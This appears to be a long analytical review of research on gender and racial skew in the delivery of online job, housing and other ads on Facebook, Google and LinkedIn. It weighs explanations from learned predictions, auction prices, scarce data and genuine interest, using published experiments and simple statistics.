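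The housing test also shows why researchers need a second ad as a baseline. A generic ad for Google, run at the same time to the same racially balanced lists, reached about the same share of Black users as the luxury rental ad. Compared with the Google ad, the ad for cheap houses for sale was the one with an unusual audience. Without that baseline, a researcher looking only at the luxury rental ad might have concluded that Facebook was steering it toward Black users.

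### Learning from a list the researchers chose

The researchers in these experiments could not see the training data. Sapiezynski and colleagues could test inheritance more directly because they studied a tool that learns from a list the advertiser supplies. They put a known group difference into the list and checked whether it reappeared in the tool's output. Facebook's ordinary Lookalike tool could use gender, while the Special Ad version could not.

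Besides the single-sex lists, the researchers made lists of 10,000 New York voters with varying proportions of men, and targeted each resulting audience with the same plain ad for Google's search engine. With both tools, the proportion of men in the audience rose with the proportion on the list. But the Lookalike audience for an evenly balanced list was about 70% male. The researchers think this may be due to competition or to ad delivery, since either would affect the two tools equally.

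The audiences also skewed toward the age of the people on the source lists, even when the tool could not use age. Lists of people aged 18 to 24 produced audiences with an average age of about 22, and lists of people over 65 produced audiences with an average age between 57 and 63.

For race, the researchers needed another method. They uploaded a list of 10,000 Black voters or 10,000 white voters from North Carolina and had Facebook build a similar audience. They then used Facebook's estimates of how many people an ad could reach to calculate what share of a much larger list of Black or white voters was in that audience. For example, if excluding the larger white list lowered the estimate by 37,000, and 81,000 people on that list were reachable, then about 46% of those 81,000 were in the audience.

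| List supplied | Tool | Share of large Black list in the audience | Share of large white list in the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In these samples, the Special Ad tool was, if anything, slightly more skewed than the ordinary one, but it was slightly less skewed when the researchers repeated the test with 20 new lists for each race. They call the racial results only suggestive because most people in the audiences were not on their voter lists and could have been of any race. The same pattern appeared for political party, but it was weaker.

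The gender and age results are better evidence of inheritance than anything in the 2019 delivery experiments, because the researchers varied a known input and the output changed to match, even when the tool had to rely on stand-in features. In ProPublica's *Facebook ads can still discriminate against women and older workers*, Alan Mislove, one of the researchers, gives the example of an advertiser supplying a list of software engineers, which could act as a stand-in for men.

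The test with Facebook's own employees is closer to what critics fear than the test with an artificial list of voters chosen by gender. The researchers generated every address of two to five letters ending in "@fb.com", more than 12 million, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. They asked for a Special Ad audience based on these people and another based on 11,000 people with random phone numbers, then ran the same job-search ad to both. The employee-based audience was 88% male, compared with 54% for the other audience. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first and 15% of the second. An employer that used the tool this way could easily have carried the results of its past hiring into the audience for its new job ads.

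Delivery could add to this skew. The researchers ran ads for supermarket jobs and artificial intelligence jobs to the audience based on random phone numbers. Women made up 72% of the people reached by the supermarket ad, and men made up 66% of those reached by the artificial intelligence ad. Fixing the tool that builds audiences would not have prevented this difference, because both ads targeted the same audience.

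### The person in the picture

Ali and colleagues varied the people shown in their job ads but got inconclusive results on whether this mattered. Kaplan and colleagues took up the question in 2022. They bought 100 stock photos of Black and white people of both sexes, from children to the elderly, and put each photo in an otherwise identical ad for a career guide. The audience was 73.8% Black for ads showing Black people and 56.3% Black for ads showing white people.

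Stock photos also differ in clothing, lighting and expression, so the researchers repeated the test with artificial faces. They generated 50,000 faces with an image model called StyleGAN 2, used other software to estimate each face's apparent age, gender and race, and worked out which changes inside the model would alter one of these traits. They could then take a single invented face and make it look older, or Black instead of white, while keeping the rest of the picture much the same. (The method was not perfect: making a face look female also tended to give it a bigger smile.)

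With age and gender held constant, showing a Black face instead of a white one raised the Black share of the audience by 23 percentage points. The same change in stock photos had raised it by 25 points in a comparable audience of younger adults. These similar results make it unlikely that clothes or backgrounds caused the increase.

In the first test with stock photos, which included users of all ages, pictures of women did not reach more women overall. Pictures of teenage girls and young women went disproportionately to men, especially men over 55, while pictures of children went more to women. When the researchers excluded older users, pictures of women did reach more women.

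The researchers then placed artificial faces in ads for the eleven kinds of job that Ali and colleagues had used. They declared these as employment ads, as Facebook required, so Facebook's targeting limits for such ads applied. The lumber ad's audience was 55% Black when the picture showed a Black man and 28% Black when it showed a white man. Most of the jobs showed a racial effect in the same direction, but the gender of the face had no significant effect on the share of women in an ad's audience.

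An employer could therefore halve the share of Black people who hear about a job by choosing a different photo. The underlying prediction could still be accurate. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research in which job ads showing more diverse people attracted more interest from minority candidates, and a model trained on clicks could have learned this correctly. Even an accurate prediction would be a problem for a Black job seeker who would have applied whoever was in the picture.

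### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the transparent-image test on Meta's current models. Imana and colleagues came closest in their 2025 study of Meta's Variance Reduction System. They advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product to lists with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. They ran every ad with and without the system, and the ads run without it show how Meta's ordinary delivery distributed them.

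For each ad, the researchers estimated what share of impressions would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible audience. The share was more than 10% for race in all 18 runs and less than 5% for gender in 15 of 18. The small gender differences are surprising, since the researchers chose the hair ad expecting it to skew toward Black women and the golf ad expecting it to skew toward white men. These two ads account for six of the gender runs, so at least three of those six were below 5%.

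Facebook's ad delivery may have become less sensitive to gender since 2019, but other explanations are possible. The ads were different, and each audience list had only 30,000 people, which gave the software fewer people to choose from. The researchers also had to estimate the makeup of the eligible audience from the ads they ran with the Variance Reduction System on. The racial result is harder to dismiss because it appeared with every ad.

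Burtch and colleagues, who had access to Meta's internal data, provide evidence on a much larger scale. In 46,912 of their tests, both versions of a campaign had the same goal, target audience, budget and bidding, much like paired ads, but the people they reached still differed. When advertisers wanted conversions, 14.4% of the measured differences exceeded a fifth of a standard deviation, compared with 5.1% when they wanted awareness. One would expect this pattern if predictions of individual response cause much of the skew. The data cover gender, age and many other features but apparently not race, and the study does not single out job ads.

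One of their results is harder to reconcile with the 2019 finding that transparent images produced a gender difference even under the reach objective. In a test of five different image ads, the advertiser chose the reach objective, limited each person to one showing a week, and ran the ads only in Facebook's main feed. After more than 1.8 million impressions, the researchers found no sign that the five audiences differed. The newer test had tighter settings and its images may have been less gendered, but Meta's delivery for reach campaigns may also have changed.

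Skew in Google's search ads was also linked to the advertiser's objective. The state agency that worked with Corpus and Koenecke ran two campaigns with identical settings, except that one sought clicks and the other sought conversions, defined as a second click on the agency's website. Over 31 weeks, men made up 55% of the click campaign's impressions among users whose gender Google had inferred, while the conversion campaign showed no consistent skew. Men also clicked at a higher rate in the click campaign, which gave Google a reason to favour them. Women were slightly more likely to convert in the conversion campaign, but Google did not favour them.

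*Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) examined more than 110,000 Facebook and Instagram ads from the 2024 European elections, none of them explicitly aimed at one gender. Men made up a larger share of the audience for populist parties' ads than for other parties' ads, even after the researchers accounted for content, competition and other targeting. The study used the parties' own ads rather than matched pairs, so an unmeasured difference could still explain the result.

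## The argument that prices and scarce data cause the skew

A platform could skew the delivery of a job ad without having learned any stereotype about the job. Other advertisers might pay more to reach women, so an employer's budget mostly buys showings to men. Or the platform might have too few responses from a small group to judge an ad properly. The economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker have done much of the research on both ideas.

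### An ad for science careers in 191 countries

For *Algorithmic Bias* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They ran one Facebook ad, a picture with the words "Information about STEM careers", as a separate campaign in each of 191 countries. Every campaign was open to men and women over 18. The website bid up to 20 cents a click, and raised that limit to as much as 60 cents in 29 mostly wealthy countries where the ad was reaching too few people.

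Men received 56% of the ad's roughly 4.5 million impressions. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men received 45% more impressions than women. Yet women who saw the ad were more likely to click on it (0.167%, compared with 0.131% for men). Lambrecht and Tucker take this to rule out the possibility that Facebook had correctly learned that women were less interested.

Lambrecht and Tucker also considered whether Facebook had absorbed local attitudes to women's work. If it had, the gap should be larger in countries where fewer women have jobs or schooling. They compared the results with World Bank figures on women's employment, education and legal equality, and found no such pattern in the number of people reached. Missing data weakens this check, because the World Bank had no figures for more than half of the countries, and Lambrecht and Tucker counted those countries as not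 scoring high. A model trained on users worldwide could also apply the same stereotype everywhere.

In 2016 Facebook suggested bids to advertisers for each age group and sex. These averaged 45 cents a click and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. The difference was 10 to 12 cents between the ages of 25 and 44, where the gap in impressions was also large. Data from an online retailer may explain the higher bids for women. The retailer had run identical campaigns for men and women, and women who clicked were more likely than men to put something in their shopping cart, so a click from a woman was probably worth more to it.

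Oddly, the STEM website paid almost exactly the same for clicks from men and women, about 12 cents. According to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker thinks tiny price differences can add up, but the difference here was a thousandth of a cent. A better explanation, from Lambrecht and Tucker's paper, is that the website had the same maximum bid for everyone, so it may have lost more of the auctions for women and paid ordinary prices in those it won.

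Corpus and Koenecke saw something similar in the Google campaigns they studied for a state agency. When the agency's click campaign was open to everyone, an impression cost about 5% more for a man than for a woman. When the agency targeted men and women separately and spent equally on each, an impression cost about 10% more for a woman, and men still made up 52% of the audience. A campaign open to everyone lets the platform skip the expensive auctions, which would explain why women cost more to reach only when the agency targeted them separately. But the campaigns ran at different times of year, so other market changes may have played a part.

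### Is the gap too large for prices to explain?

Lambrecht and Tucker ran similar ads on three other platforms in the United States, with budgets of $100 to $181 each. Men received more impressions on all three.

| Platform | Women's share of impressions | Click rate, women | Click rate, men | Cost per click, women | Cost per click, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (191 countries) | 44% | 0.167% | 0.131% | $0.12 | $0.12 |
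| Google Display Network | 41% | 1.71% | 0.97% | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Instagram | 14% | 0.27% | 0.59% | $1.74 | $0.95 |
| Twitter | 44% | not available | not available | not available | not available |

(The Google figure leaves out the 13% of impressions for which Google did not know the user's gender.)

Instagram had the most skewed audience and was the only platform where men were known to click more than women. Lambrecht and Tucker accept that this difference in click rates may have added to the skew there.

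The size of the skew on Facebook depends on the baseline. Lambrecht and Tucker report that women make up 59% of Facebook's active users worldwide but only 44% of its profiles. An audience that is 56% male is therefore heavily skewed compared with active users but matches the profiles. Neither baseline is quite right, because the website paused each campaign after about 5,000 people had seen the ad, which gave small countries far more weight than their number of users would.

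The price difference may also be too small to explain the skew. If Facebook had predicted the click rates correctly, showing the STEM ad to a woman would have been worth 27% more than showing it to a man, because the bid per click was the same. The suggested bids for women were only about 12% higher. Prices could still explain the result if women click more on ads in general, since rival ads would then also be worth more when shown to women. But Facebook may have underestimated women's interest in STEM careers, as the critics would expect.

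The higher click rate among women does not show whether the skew came from expensive rival bids or from predictions that were too low for most women. In either case, if the ad could win an auction for a woman only when Facebook predicted that she was unusually likely to click, the women who saw it would be more interested in it than the men who did. Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on rival bids "suggestive rather than conclusive", which seems right.

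The price explanation fits a study of teenagers less well. For *STEM and teens* (2019), Cecere, Jean and colleagues ran 101 simultaneous campaigns, each aimed at one high school. Girls received on average 24 fewer impressions than boys, although girls aged 18 and 19 were more likely to click. Few teenagers do the household shopping, and Lambrecht and Tucker found no sign that girls aged 13 to 17 cost more to reach than boys.

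### The same ad at six budgets

Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by changing only an ad's budget. They ran several copies of the same ad on Facebook at each daily limit of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. The audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest. The correlation between the budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ad was open to all US adults and −0.73 when they used lists of random phone numbers (−1 would be a perfect straight-line fall).

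This is better evidence than the STEM campaigns provide, because the researchers controlled the cause. An employer with little money can reach a more male audience than a richer employer running the same ad.

The test doesn't show why men were cheaper to reach, though. In the earlier auction example, a higher bid removed a skew that came entirely from the platform's predictions, and the same thing could have happened on Facebook. By Lambrecht and Tucker's figures, 46% of Facebook's US users were men, so the high-budget audience looked roughly like the user base. One would expect that from any ad with a bid high enough to win auctions for almost anyone, whatever had caused the earlier skew.

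### How fair advertisers can produce an unfair result

The computer scientists Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove that competition alone can produce an unfair result. They start from a definition called individual fairness, which requires an advertiser to treat two people similarly if they are similar for the advertiser's purpose:

**|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)**

Here p(u) and p(v) are the probabilities that the advertiser bids to show its ad to persons u and v, and D(u, v) measures how much the two people differ in ways relevant to the ad. If two people are equally qualified for a job, D is zero, and a fair employer must bid for both with the same probability.

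Suppose an employer bids for a certain man and a certain woman with probability 0.8 each, because they are equally qualified. A shop that sells household goods bids for her with probability 0.6 and for him with probability 0.2, because she has been looking for furniture and he has not. The shop pays more, so it wins whenever both bid. The job ad then appears only if the employer bids and the shop does not:

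- For the woman: (1 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.32
- For the man: (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.64

He is twice as likely to see the job ad, even though the employer treated them the same and the shop had a legitimate reason not to. Neither advertiser has learned anything about who does which job.

Dwork and Ilvento show that this does not depend on the shop always winning. Whatever rule the platform uses to choose between two competing ads, some pair of advertisers will each be fair alone but unfair together. They prove only that such pairs exist, but they think the problem occurs often in practice and cite the STEM ads as an example.

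The effect can also fall on groups that nobody is checking. An employer might verify that its ads reach men and women of each race equally and still fail to reach parents, because shops bid heavily for them. The employer might not notice, since it may not be allowed to ask who has children.

In the remedy Dwork and Ilvento offer, the platform first picks an advertiser at random, ignoring who the user is, and then lets only that advertiser decide whether to show its ad. If the platform picks the employer half the time, the man and the woman each see the job ad with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. But the man's slot would stay empty half the time, compared with 16% of the time under competition, which gives a platform that earns money by filling slots a reason not to adopt the remedy.

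### Arrest ads beside Black names

Prices have received more attention as a cause of gender skew than of racial skew. For race, the better-known puzzle involves Google ads. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) searched for the full names of 2,184 real people whose first names were much more common among either Black or white babies. She ran the searches on Google's own site and on Reuters.com, a news site that carried Google ads. Many searches brought up ads for Instant Checkmate, which sells public records. Some of these ads were neutral, and others suggested that the person had been arrested.

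On Reuters, 86% of the company's ads for people named DeShawn suggested an arrest, compared with 23% for people named Jill. Overall, such ads were 25% more likely to appear for names associated with Black people. Exceptions included Dustin, a mostly white name, at 81%, and Aisha, a mostly Black name, at 30%. The ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone with that name.

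On Google's own site, 90% of the company's ads suggested an arrest, so the wording varied much less. The main difference was whether the ads appeared at all. Sweeney saw 30 of them when she searched for 36 people named Tyrone, and none when she searched for 60 people named Emma.

Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it had given Google the same ad text for groups of last names, regardless of first name. If so, the difference arose after the company submitted its ads. People may have clicked more often on arrest ads beside Black names, and Google's software may have learned to show them there, which would be historical bias of the kind critics describe. Sweeney had no access to the click data and left open whether Instant Checkmate, Google or society was at fault.

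### Learning more slowly about rare names

In *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) looked for an explanation that does not depend on biased clicks. They placed Google search ads themselves, so they could see data that Sweeney could not. They combined 62 first names from Sweeney's study with 14 common surnames, dropped three full names that belonged to well-known people, and set up a separate campaign for each of the remaining 865. Every campaign showed the same ad for federal government jobs.

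After six weeks, 22% of the campaigns for Black names were still eligible to appear, compared with 11% of those for white names. Click rates were nearly identical, at 0.53% and 0.56%. The gap in eligibility arose because Google had less data on the Black-name campaigns. People searched for the white names almost three times as often, and the average white-name campaign had received 88 impressions, compared with 13 for a Black-name one. Google had given a quality score to 95% of the white-name campaigns and 74% of the Black-name ones. Every score it gave was low, and ads with low scores usually stopped appearing.

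An unpopular ad can keep appearing for longer beside a rare name because Google takes longer to find out that it is unpopular. Lambrecht and Tucker illustrate the effect with a group of 300 Black people and a group of 3,000 white people. If an algorithm needs to show a bad ad to 100 people in each group before rejecting it, a third of the Black group will see it but only about 3% of the white group.

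The search data largely support this explanation. Before any adjustment, Black-name campaigns were 11 percentage points more likely to be eligible at the end. Adjusting for the number of impressions and searches reduced the gap to under five points, which could be due to chance. Prices may also have contributed more than the "small part" of the difference that Lambrecht and Tucker attribute to them. Adjusting for other advertisers' bids, before accounting for the number of searches, cut the gap from about 10 points to 6.5.

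Google can judge an ad on very little evidence. In a second test, Lambrecht and Tucker advertised potentially useful information about employment law to people searching for religious discrimination. Within a day, Google had given a low quality score to the campaign for "discrimination muslim" after 20 impressions and no clicks, and to the one for "discrimination jewish" after 18 impressions and one click. Most of the campaigns for other faiths had received two impressions or fewer and were still running. The people whose searches triggered the ad most often were therefore the first to lose it. Slow learning can help or harm a small group, depending on the ad.

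It is unclear how far this explains Sweeney's results. Slow learning could help explain why Instant Checkmate's ads kept appearing for Tyrone on Google's own site but not for Emma. It explains the wording on Reuters less well, because it would leave more arrest ads beside Black names only if people generally disliked that wording and Google had already dropped it for more common names. Lambrecht and Tucker also say they cannot rule out a deliberate policy by advertisers.

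### How much of the skew can each account explain?

Prices can't explain the largest differences in the Facebook experiments. Ali and colleagues' ads for lumber and supermarket cashier jobs competed against the same advertisers but skewed in opposite directions, and their shares of men differed by 75 percentage points. Raising the budget from $1 to $50 a day changed the share of men by a little over ten points. The two tests used different ads, so the comparison is rough, but for strongly gendered jobs the platform's predictions seem to matter several times as much as prices.

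Paired ads can't measure the whole effect of prices, however. If higher bids from rival advertisers reduce the female share of both ads' audiences by five percentage points, the difference between the two ads stays the same and a paired test doesn't detect the effect. These tests therefore show that predictions have a large effect, but they don't rule out a large effect from prices. Prices could be the main cause of any skew in the delivery of an ad that isn't strongly associated with either sex. Lambrecht and Tucker's STEM campaigns used only one ad, so they could not separate the effect of women being more expensive to reach in general from that of a prediction about women and science.

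Scarce data explain even less of the gender skew in job ads, because women are not a small group on Facebook. Slow learning during a campaign also doesn't fit Ali and colleagues' finding that delivery was already skewed at the start of a run. Scarce data are a more plausible explanation for skew involving race, small religious groups and rare search terms. The explanation is strongest where a platform judges each search term separately, as Google did with the names. Meta's models draw on responses to similar ads, so they should depend less on data from one small campaign. Nobody has measured how much slow learning contributes to racial skew in job or housing ads.

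### Where the prices come from

Prices can themselves reflect learned bias. A rival ad that beats a job ad for a woman's attention wins on its total value, a score that includes a prediction of how she will respond to it. If the platform has learned that women buy more household goods, it will give ads for those goods higher scores for women. The job ad will then lose more often, even if the platform has learned nothing about women and jobs.

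Past inequality can also affect ad delivery through prices. Lambrecht and Tucker cite an estimate that women control $4.3 trillion of the $5.9 trillion that American consumers spend each year, and press reports that advertisers value young women partly because they traditionally manage household expenses. If women do more of the shopping because households have long expected them to, that expectation affects who sees a job ad by changing the price of reaching women. Whether this counts as inheriting historical bias depends partly on the definition, since the model would be reproducing a group difference from past shopping data, though not one about the job.

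Even if prices cause the skew, Facebook still bears some responsibility, because it chose to sell job ads and cosmetics ads in the same auction and to seek the cheapest results for each advertiser. Ranking ads by total value is part of how it earns revenue, so a skew caused by prices would still result from the revenue objective that critics blame, even if every prediction about the job ad were correct.

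Competition is also unlikely to correct the problem. The economist Gary Becker argued that employers who discriminate put themselves at a disadvantage, because rivals can hire the rejected workers for less. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that advertising reverses this incentive. The people who miss the job ad are the ones who cost more to reach, so an advertiser saves money by not reaching them.

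An employer willing to pay more might still try to reach women with a separate campaign aimed only at them. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this with the STEM ad, Facebook rejected it because its rules against employment discrimination forbade job ads that exclude either sex.

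## The argument that skew reflects real interest and qualifications

More men than women may see an ad for lumber work simply because more men want to work in lumber. If so, the platform's predictions are roughly right, and if the system ignored them, employers would get fewer applicants and users would see ads they don't care about. This defence is harder to answer than the argument from prices, because those who make it accept that the predictions cause the skew and deny only that the predictions are biased.

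Facebook made a short version of this argument in 2021, when its spokesperson Tom Channick told the news site The Intercept that the system tries to serve people the ads "they will be most interested in". Meta also tells advertisers that a more relevant ad can win an auction against higher bids, according to the Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025), which opened the civil rights group's lawsuit against the company. In principle, the employer gets more applicants for its money, and users see fewer ads that waste their time.

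The employer's choice of objective can strengthen the defence. If an employer asks for conversions and men are more likely to apply, a platform that shows the ad to more men is doing what the employer paid for.

The argument also has a legal version, based on qualifications. Title VII, the main US federal law against job discrimination, lets employers prefer people who meet "bona fide occupational qualifications", which are requirements necessary to do the job. Imana and colleagues (2021) expected platforms to use this exception to defend skewed delivery, although it is unclear whether Title VII applies to ad platforms.

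Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) is more cautious than the spokesperson was. It gives the example of younger people who see more ads for certain kinds of work because they click on them more often, a difference that "may be reasonable at first glance". But it also mentions women who show less interest in physics careers because they have had fewer role models in the field. Meta accepts that people's preferences can reflect historical injustice, and that a model can overestimate or underestimate a group's interest. Better modelling could correct the inaccurate estimates, but it wouldn't remove the effect of historical injustice, because the model would be predicting those preferences correctly.

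### What a perfect predictor would do

Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, simulated a platform that makes no prediction errors. It knows each user's exact chance of clicking on a job ad and shows the ad if

**p × α > β**

Here p is the user's chance of clicking, α is what the platform earns from a click, and β is what it would earn by showing something else. In one scenario α is 1 and β is 0.03, so the ad goes to all users, men and women alike, who have more than a 3% chance of clicking.

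Men and women differ only in how likely they are to click. In the most unequal version of this scenario, the average chance is 4.8% for men and 0.5% for women. Most people in both groups have almost no chance of clicking, and a few have a high one. The results below come from the model's formulas, first for a platform that maximizes its own earnings and then for one that must show the ad to equal shares of men and women.

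| | Men, no constraint | Women, no constraint | Men, equal delivery | Women, equal delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who see the ad | 16% | 1.7% | 13% | 13% |
| Click rate among those who see it | 29% | 28% | 34% | 4% |
| Share of would-be clickers who see it | 97% | 97% | 95% | nearly 100% |

With equal numbers of men and women online, the unconstrained platform produces an audience that is 90% male. That happens to match the most skewed lumber ads of 2019, but the platform has made no mistakes. Nearly every woman who would have clicked on the ad has seen it, so equal delivery would mostly add women who wouldn't click on it.

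Whether the unconstrained result is fair depends on the definition of fairness. It badly violates statistical parity, which requires equal delivery to both groups. It almost satisfies predictive parity, which requires equal click rates among the people in each group who see the ad, and equality of opportunity, which requires the ad to reach the same share of each group's likely clickers. When groups differ in their underlying click rates, a platform generally can't satisfy all three.

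The definitions also differ in cost. In the simulation, statistical parity reduced the platform's earnings from the auctions in question by about 4%, compared with about 0.01% for predictive parity. (*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, which reports the same trade-off, reprints this simulation, so it is not separate evidence.)

Baumann and colleagues do not conclude that the skew is harmless. They count a user as better off for seeing a job ad, whether or not the user clicks, because the ad reveals an opportunity. The women in the example lose a great deal by that measure, but almost nothing if only clicks count. Clicks seem the better measure for shoe ads, though the choice is less clear for job ads. A woman who scrolls past a vacancy today may remember it when she next needs work, but the ad is surely worth more to someone who wants the job now.

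The simulation shows that heavy skew can arise without error or prejudice. It can't show that Facebook's skew arises this way, because it uses invented click rates and assumes a perfect predictor.

### Right about a group, wrong about a person

Suppose the platform in the same example knows only its users' gender. It predicts a 4.8% chance of clicking for every man and 0.5% for every woman, and both figures are correct on average. Since the cut-off is 3%, every man sees the ad and no woman does, not even the 0.5% who would have clicked. When the platform could tell individuals apart, it reached 97% of those women.

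A prediction can be accurate for a group as a whole and still be wrong about the members who are interested. Real platforms have data on far more than gender, but people rarely click on job ads, so the models have to rely partly on how similar people behaved. The more they do this, the less relevance can justify not showing the ad to a woman who would have wanted the job.

The lawyer Brody (2025) makes a similar objection in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, drawing on the law of racial segregation. In *Henderson v. United States*, a 1950 railway case, the Supreme Court held that limited demand could not justify discrimination against a particular passenger. Brody argues that relatively low interest among women likewise cannot justify an algorithm steering job ads away from them. Brody has a stake in the argument, having led the legal team that developed the case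 against Meta.

The comparison is imperfect because a railway passenger asks to be served, while nobody asks Facebook for a particular job ad, and no ad can reach everyone. The comparison is also weaker if the platform judges each person individually, but outsiders can't see how much Meta's predictions depend on a person's own behaviour and how much on the behaviour of similar people.

### Jobs with the same requirements and different workforces

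In 2021 Imana and colleagues tested the argument that skew reflects differences in qualifications. They bought paired ads for three kinds of job. Each pair advertised real vacancies at two employers that wanted similar skills but employed different proportions of women.

| Job | Employer expected to draw more men | Employer expected to draw more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 2% of drivers are women | Instacart: over 50% of drivers are women |
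| Software engineer | Nvidia: perhaps 14% of technical staff are women | Netflix: 35% of technical staff are women |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: 17.9% women across car dealerships | Reeds Jewelers: 62% women across jewellery stores |

Some of these figures are approximate. The one for Domino's comes from a British pay report, although the job was in North Carolina, and the sales figures cover whole industries.

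The design works even if the audience contains more qualified men than qualified women. Suppose three times as many men as women in the audience could do a software job. A platform that selected people by qualification would show both the Nvidia and Netflix software ads mainly to men, but the proportion of women would be about the same for each. If it shows the Netflix ad to a higher proportion of women, the difference must have another cause.

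The researchers ran the ads on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021. Each ad had a budget of $50 and ran for up to a day. The pictures showed a company logo or office, and the audiences were lists of North Carolina voters with roughly equal numbers of men and women. The researchers asked both platforms to show the ads to people likely to respond, which they thought most employers would also do. They ran every pair of ads three times, with a different list each time.

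LinkedIn, unlike Facebook, doesn't report the gender of an ad's viewers, so the researchers used men from one half of the state's counties and women from the other half. They could then tell a viewer's gender from the viewer's county. They reversed the halves for some lists, which gave them more audiences for repeating their tests.

In all nine tests on Facebook, the employer with more women on its staff reached relatively more women, and the difference was statistically significant. On LinkedIn, there was no significant difference in eight of the nine tests.

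This is good evidence that qualifications do not explain all of Facebook's skew. It is strongest for the driving jobs, which are the simplest to compare. A car dealer and a jeweller might value different experience, and two software jobs could differ in ways not shown in their general requirements. Still, it would be an odd coincidence if such differences matched the makeup of the workforce in all three kinds of job.

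### How much the LinkedIn result rules out

LinkedIn's results look like proof that a platform can find likely applicants without skewing job ads by gender. The samples were too small to show that. For one of the three audiences, the researchers published the number of men and women who saw each LinkedIn ad:

- Domino's: 241 men and 233 women, so 49.2% women
- Instacart: 194 men and 232 women, so 54.5% women

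The gap is 5.3 percentage points, in the direction of the two workforces. Women make up 51.7% of both audiences combined, so the standard test gives

**Z = (0.545 − 0.492) / √[0.517 × 0.483 × (1/426 + 1/474)] ≈ 1.6**

The researchers required a Z of at least 1.96, which corresponds to a gap of about 6.5 points in a sample of this size. Their result is compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 12 points in the expected direction to one point in the opposite direction. If LinkedIn's delivery differed by 5.3 points, a test this small would detect it only about a third of the time.

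The other two pairs make a consistent pattern on LinkedIn less likely. With the same audience, the share of women among viewers was nearly the same for Nvidia (52.7%) and Netflix (53.1%). For the sales jobs, the gap was the opposite of what was expected, with 52.5% women for the car dealer and 46.4% for the jeweller, but it was too small to be significant.

The only statistically significant LinkedIn result also involved the sales jobs, but with a different audience. The study contradicts itself about the direction of this result, first calling it the opposite of what the researchers expected and then describing it as more women seeing the jeweller's ad, which is what they expected. Either way, the result may mean little, because nine independent tests at this threshold have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive.

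The LinkedIn figures are also incomplete. To protect privacy, LinkedIn hides a viewer's county when two or fewer people there have seen the ad, which left the gender of 31% to 44% of viewers unknown in the published counts. The researchers think these viewers are unlikely to change the conclusion, but they could, because the gaps are only five or six points.

Even so, LinkedIn's delivery was probably less skewed than Facebook's. For the sales jobs, Facebook's Z scores were 11 or more. Even if each Facebook ad had been shown 5,000 times, a score of 11 would mean a gap of about 11 percentage points between the two employers, which would probably have been visible in LinkedIn's smaller samples.

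That contrast counts somewhat against the relevance defence. If men and women differed so much in their interest in these jobs, one might expect LinkedIn, which was also looking for likely applicants, to have found the same difference. But LinkedIn's users are a different group, and it may have been worse at predicting what they would click on.

### When the advertiser asks only for reach

A platform can argue that the employer is responsible for the conversion objective because the employer chose it. To see how much the choice of objective matters, Imana and colleagues reran the same pairs of ads on Facebook with the reach objective.

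The gaps between paired employers were smaller for all three kinds of job, but the difference was still significant in seven of the nine tests. The exceptions were one test of the driver ads and one of the sales ads.

Part of the skew in the first experiment therefore seems to have come from asking Facebook to find likely applicants. But the two experiments ran one after the other, so some of the drop in skew could be due to changed conditions. The remaining skew is harder to defend, because an employer who asks for reach has not asked Facebook to find the people most likely to respond.

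Imana and colleagues hold the platform responsible for skew under the reach objective but consider responsibility debatable under the conversion objective. Even under the conversion objective, they argue, the platform may have a duty to prevent discrimination, because it designs the predictions and the advertiser has declared that the ad is for a job. An employer's request for applicants also does not necessarily imply a preference for men.

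### Equal qualifications do not mean equal interest

The 2021 audit controls for qualifications but not for interest in each employer. Among people equally qualified for sales jobs, men may prefer working for a car dealer and women for a jeweller, in which case Facebook's predictions could have been right.

Some of the clicks may not have reflected interest in the job. Many people know Nvidia for the graphics cards used in computer games, and Netflix for its films. If the model learned from how people responded to these companies' other ads and posts, it might have sent the job ads to their customers. The difference between the audiences would then be real but have little to do with who wanted to work there.

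Aleksandra Korolova, who co-wrote the audit, told The Intercept that users' past behaviour could cause skew. She objected that Facebook might then be overriding advertisers' wish for "broad and diverse outreach" in favour of its own long-term business interests. Her objection applies more to ads bought for reach than to ads bought for conversions. It also shifts the argument from whether the predictions are accurate to whether Facebook should act on them.

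Click rates can mislead as a measure of interest because the platform chooses who sees an ad. In the unconstrained example from a simulation by Baumann and colleagues, women were a tenth as likely as men to click overall. Yet 28% of the women who saw the ad clicked on it, compared with 29% of the men, because the platform had shown it only to people who were likely to click. Similar click rates among viewers therefore don't prove that men and women in general are equally interested. To compare their interest, a researcher would need click rates for men and women whom the platform had chosen at random.

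Application counts, where available, are a useful alternative measure of interest. The Equal Rights Center describes a case that ProPublica reported in 2019. The Muslim Public Affairs Council, an American advocacy group, advertised a summer internship on Facebook with a picture of six young men and women. The ad's audience was 73% male, although far more women than men apply for the internship. This counts against the idea that Facebook was following interest. But the case involved a single ad with no paired ad for comparison, and higher prices for reaching women could have contributed to the skew.

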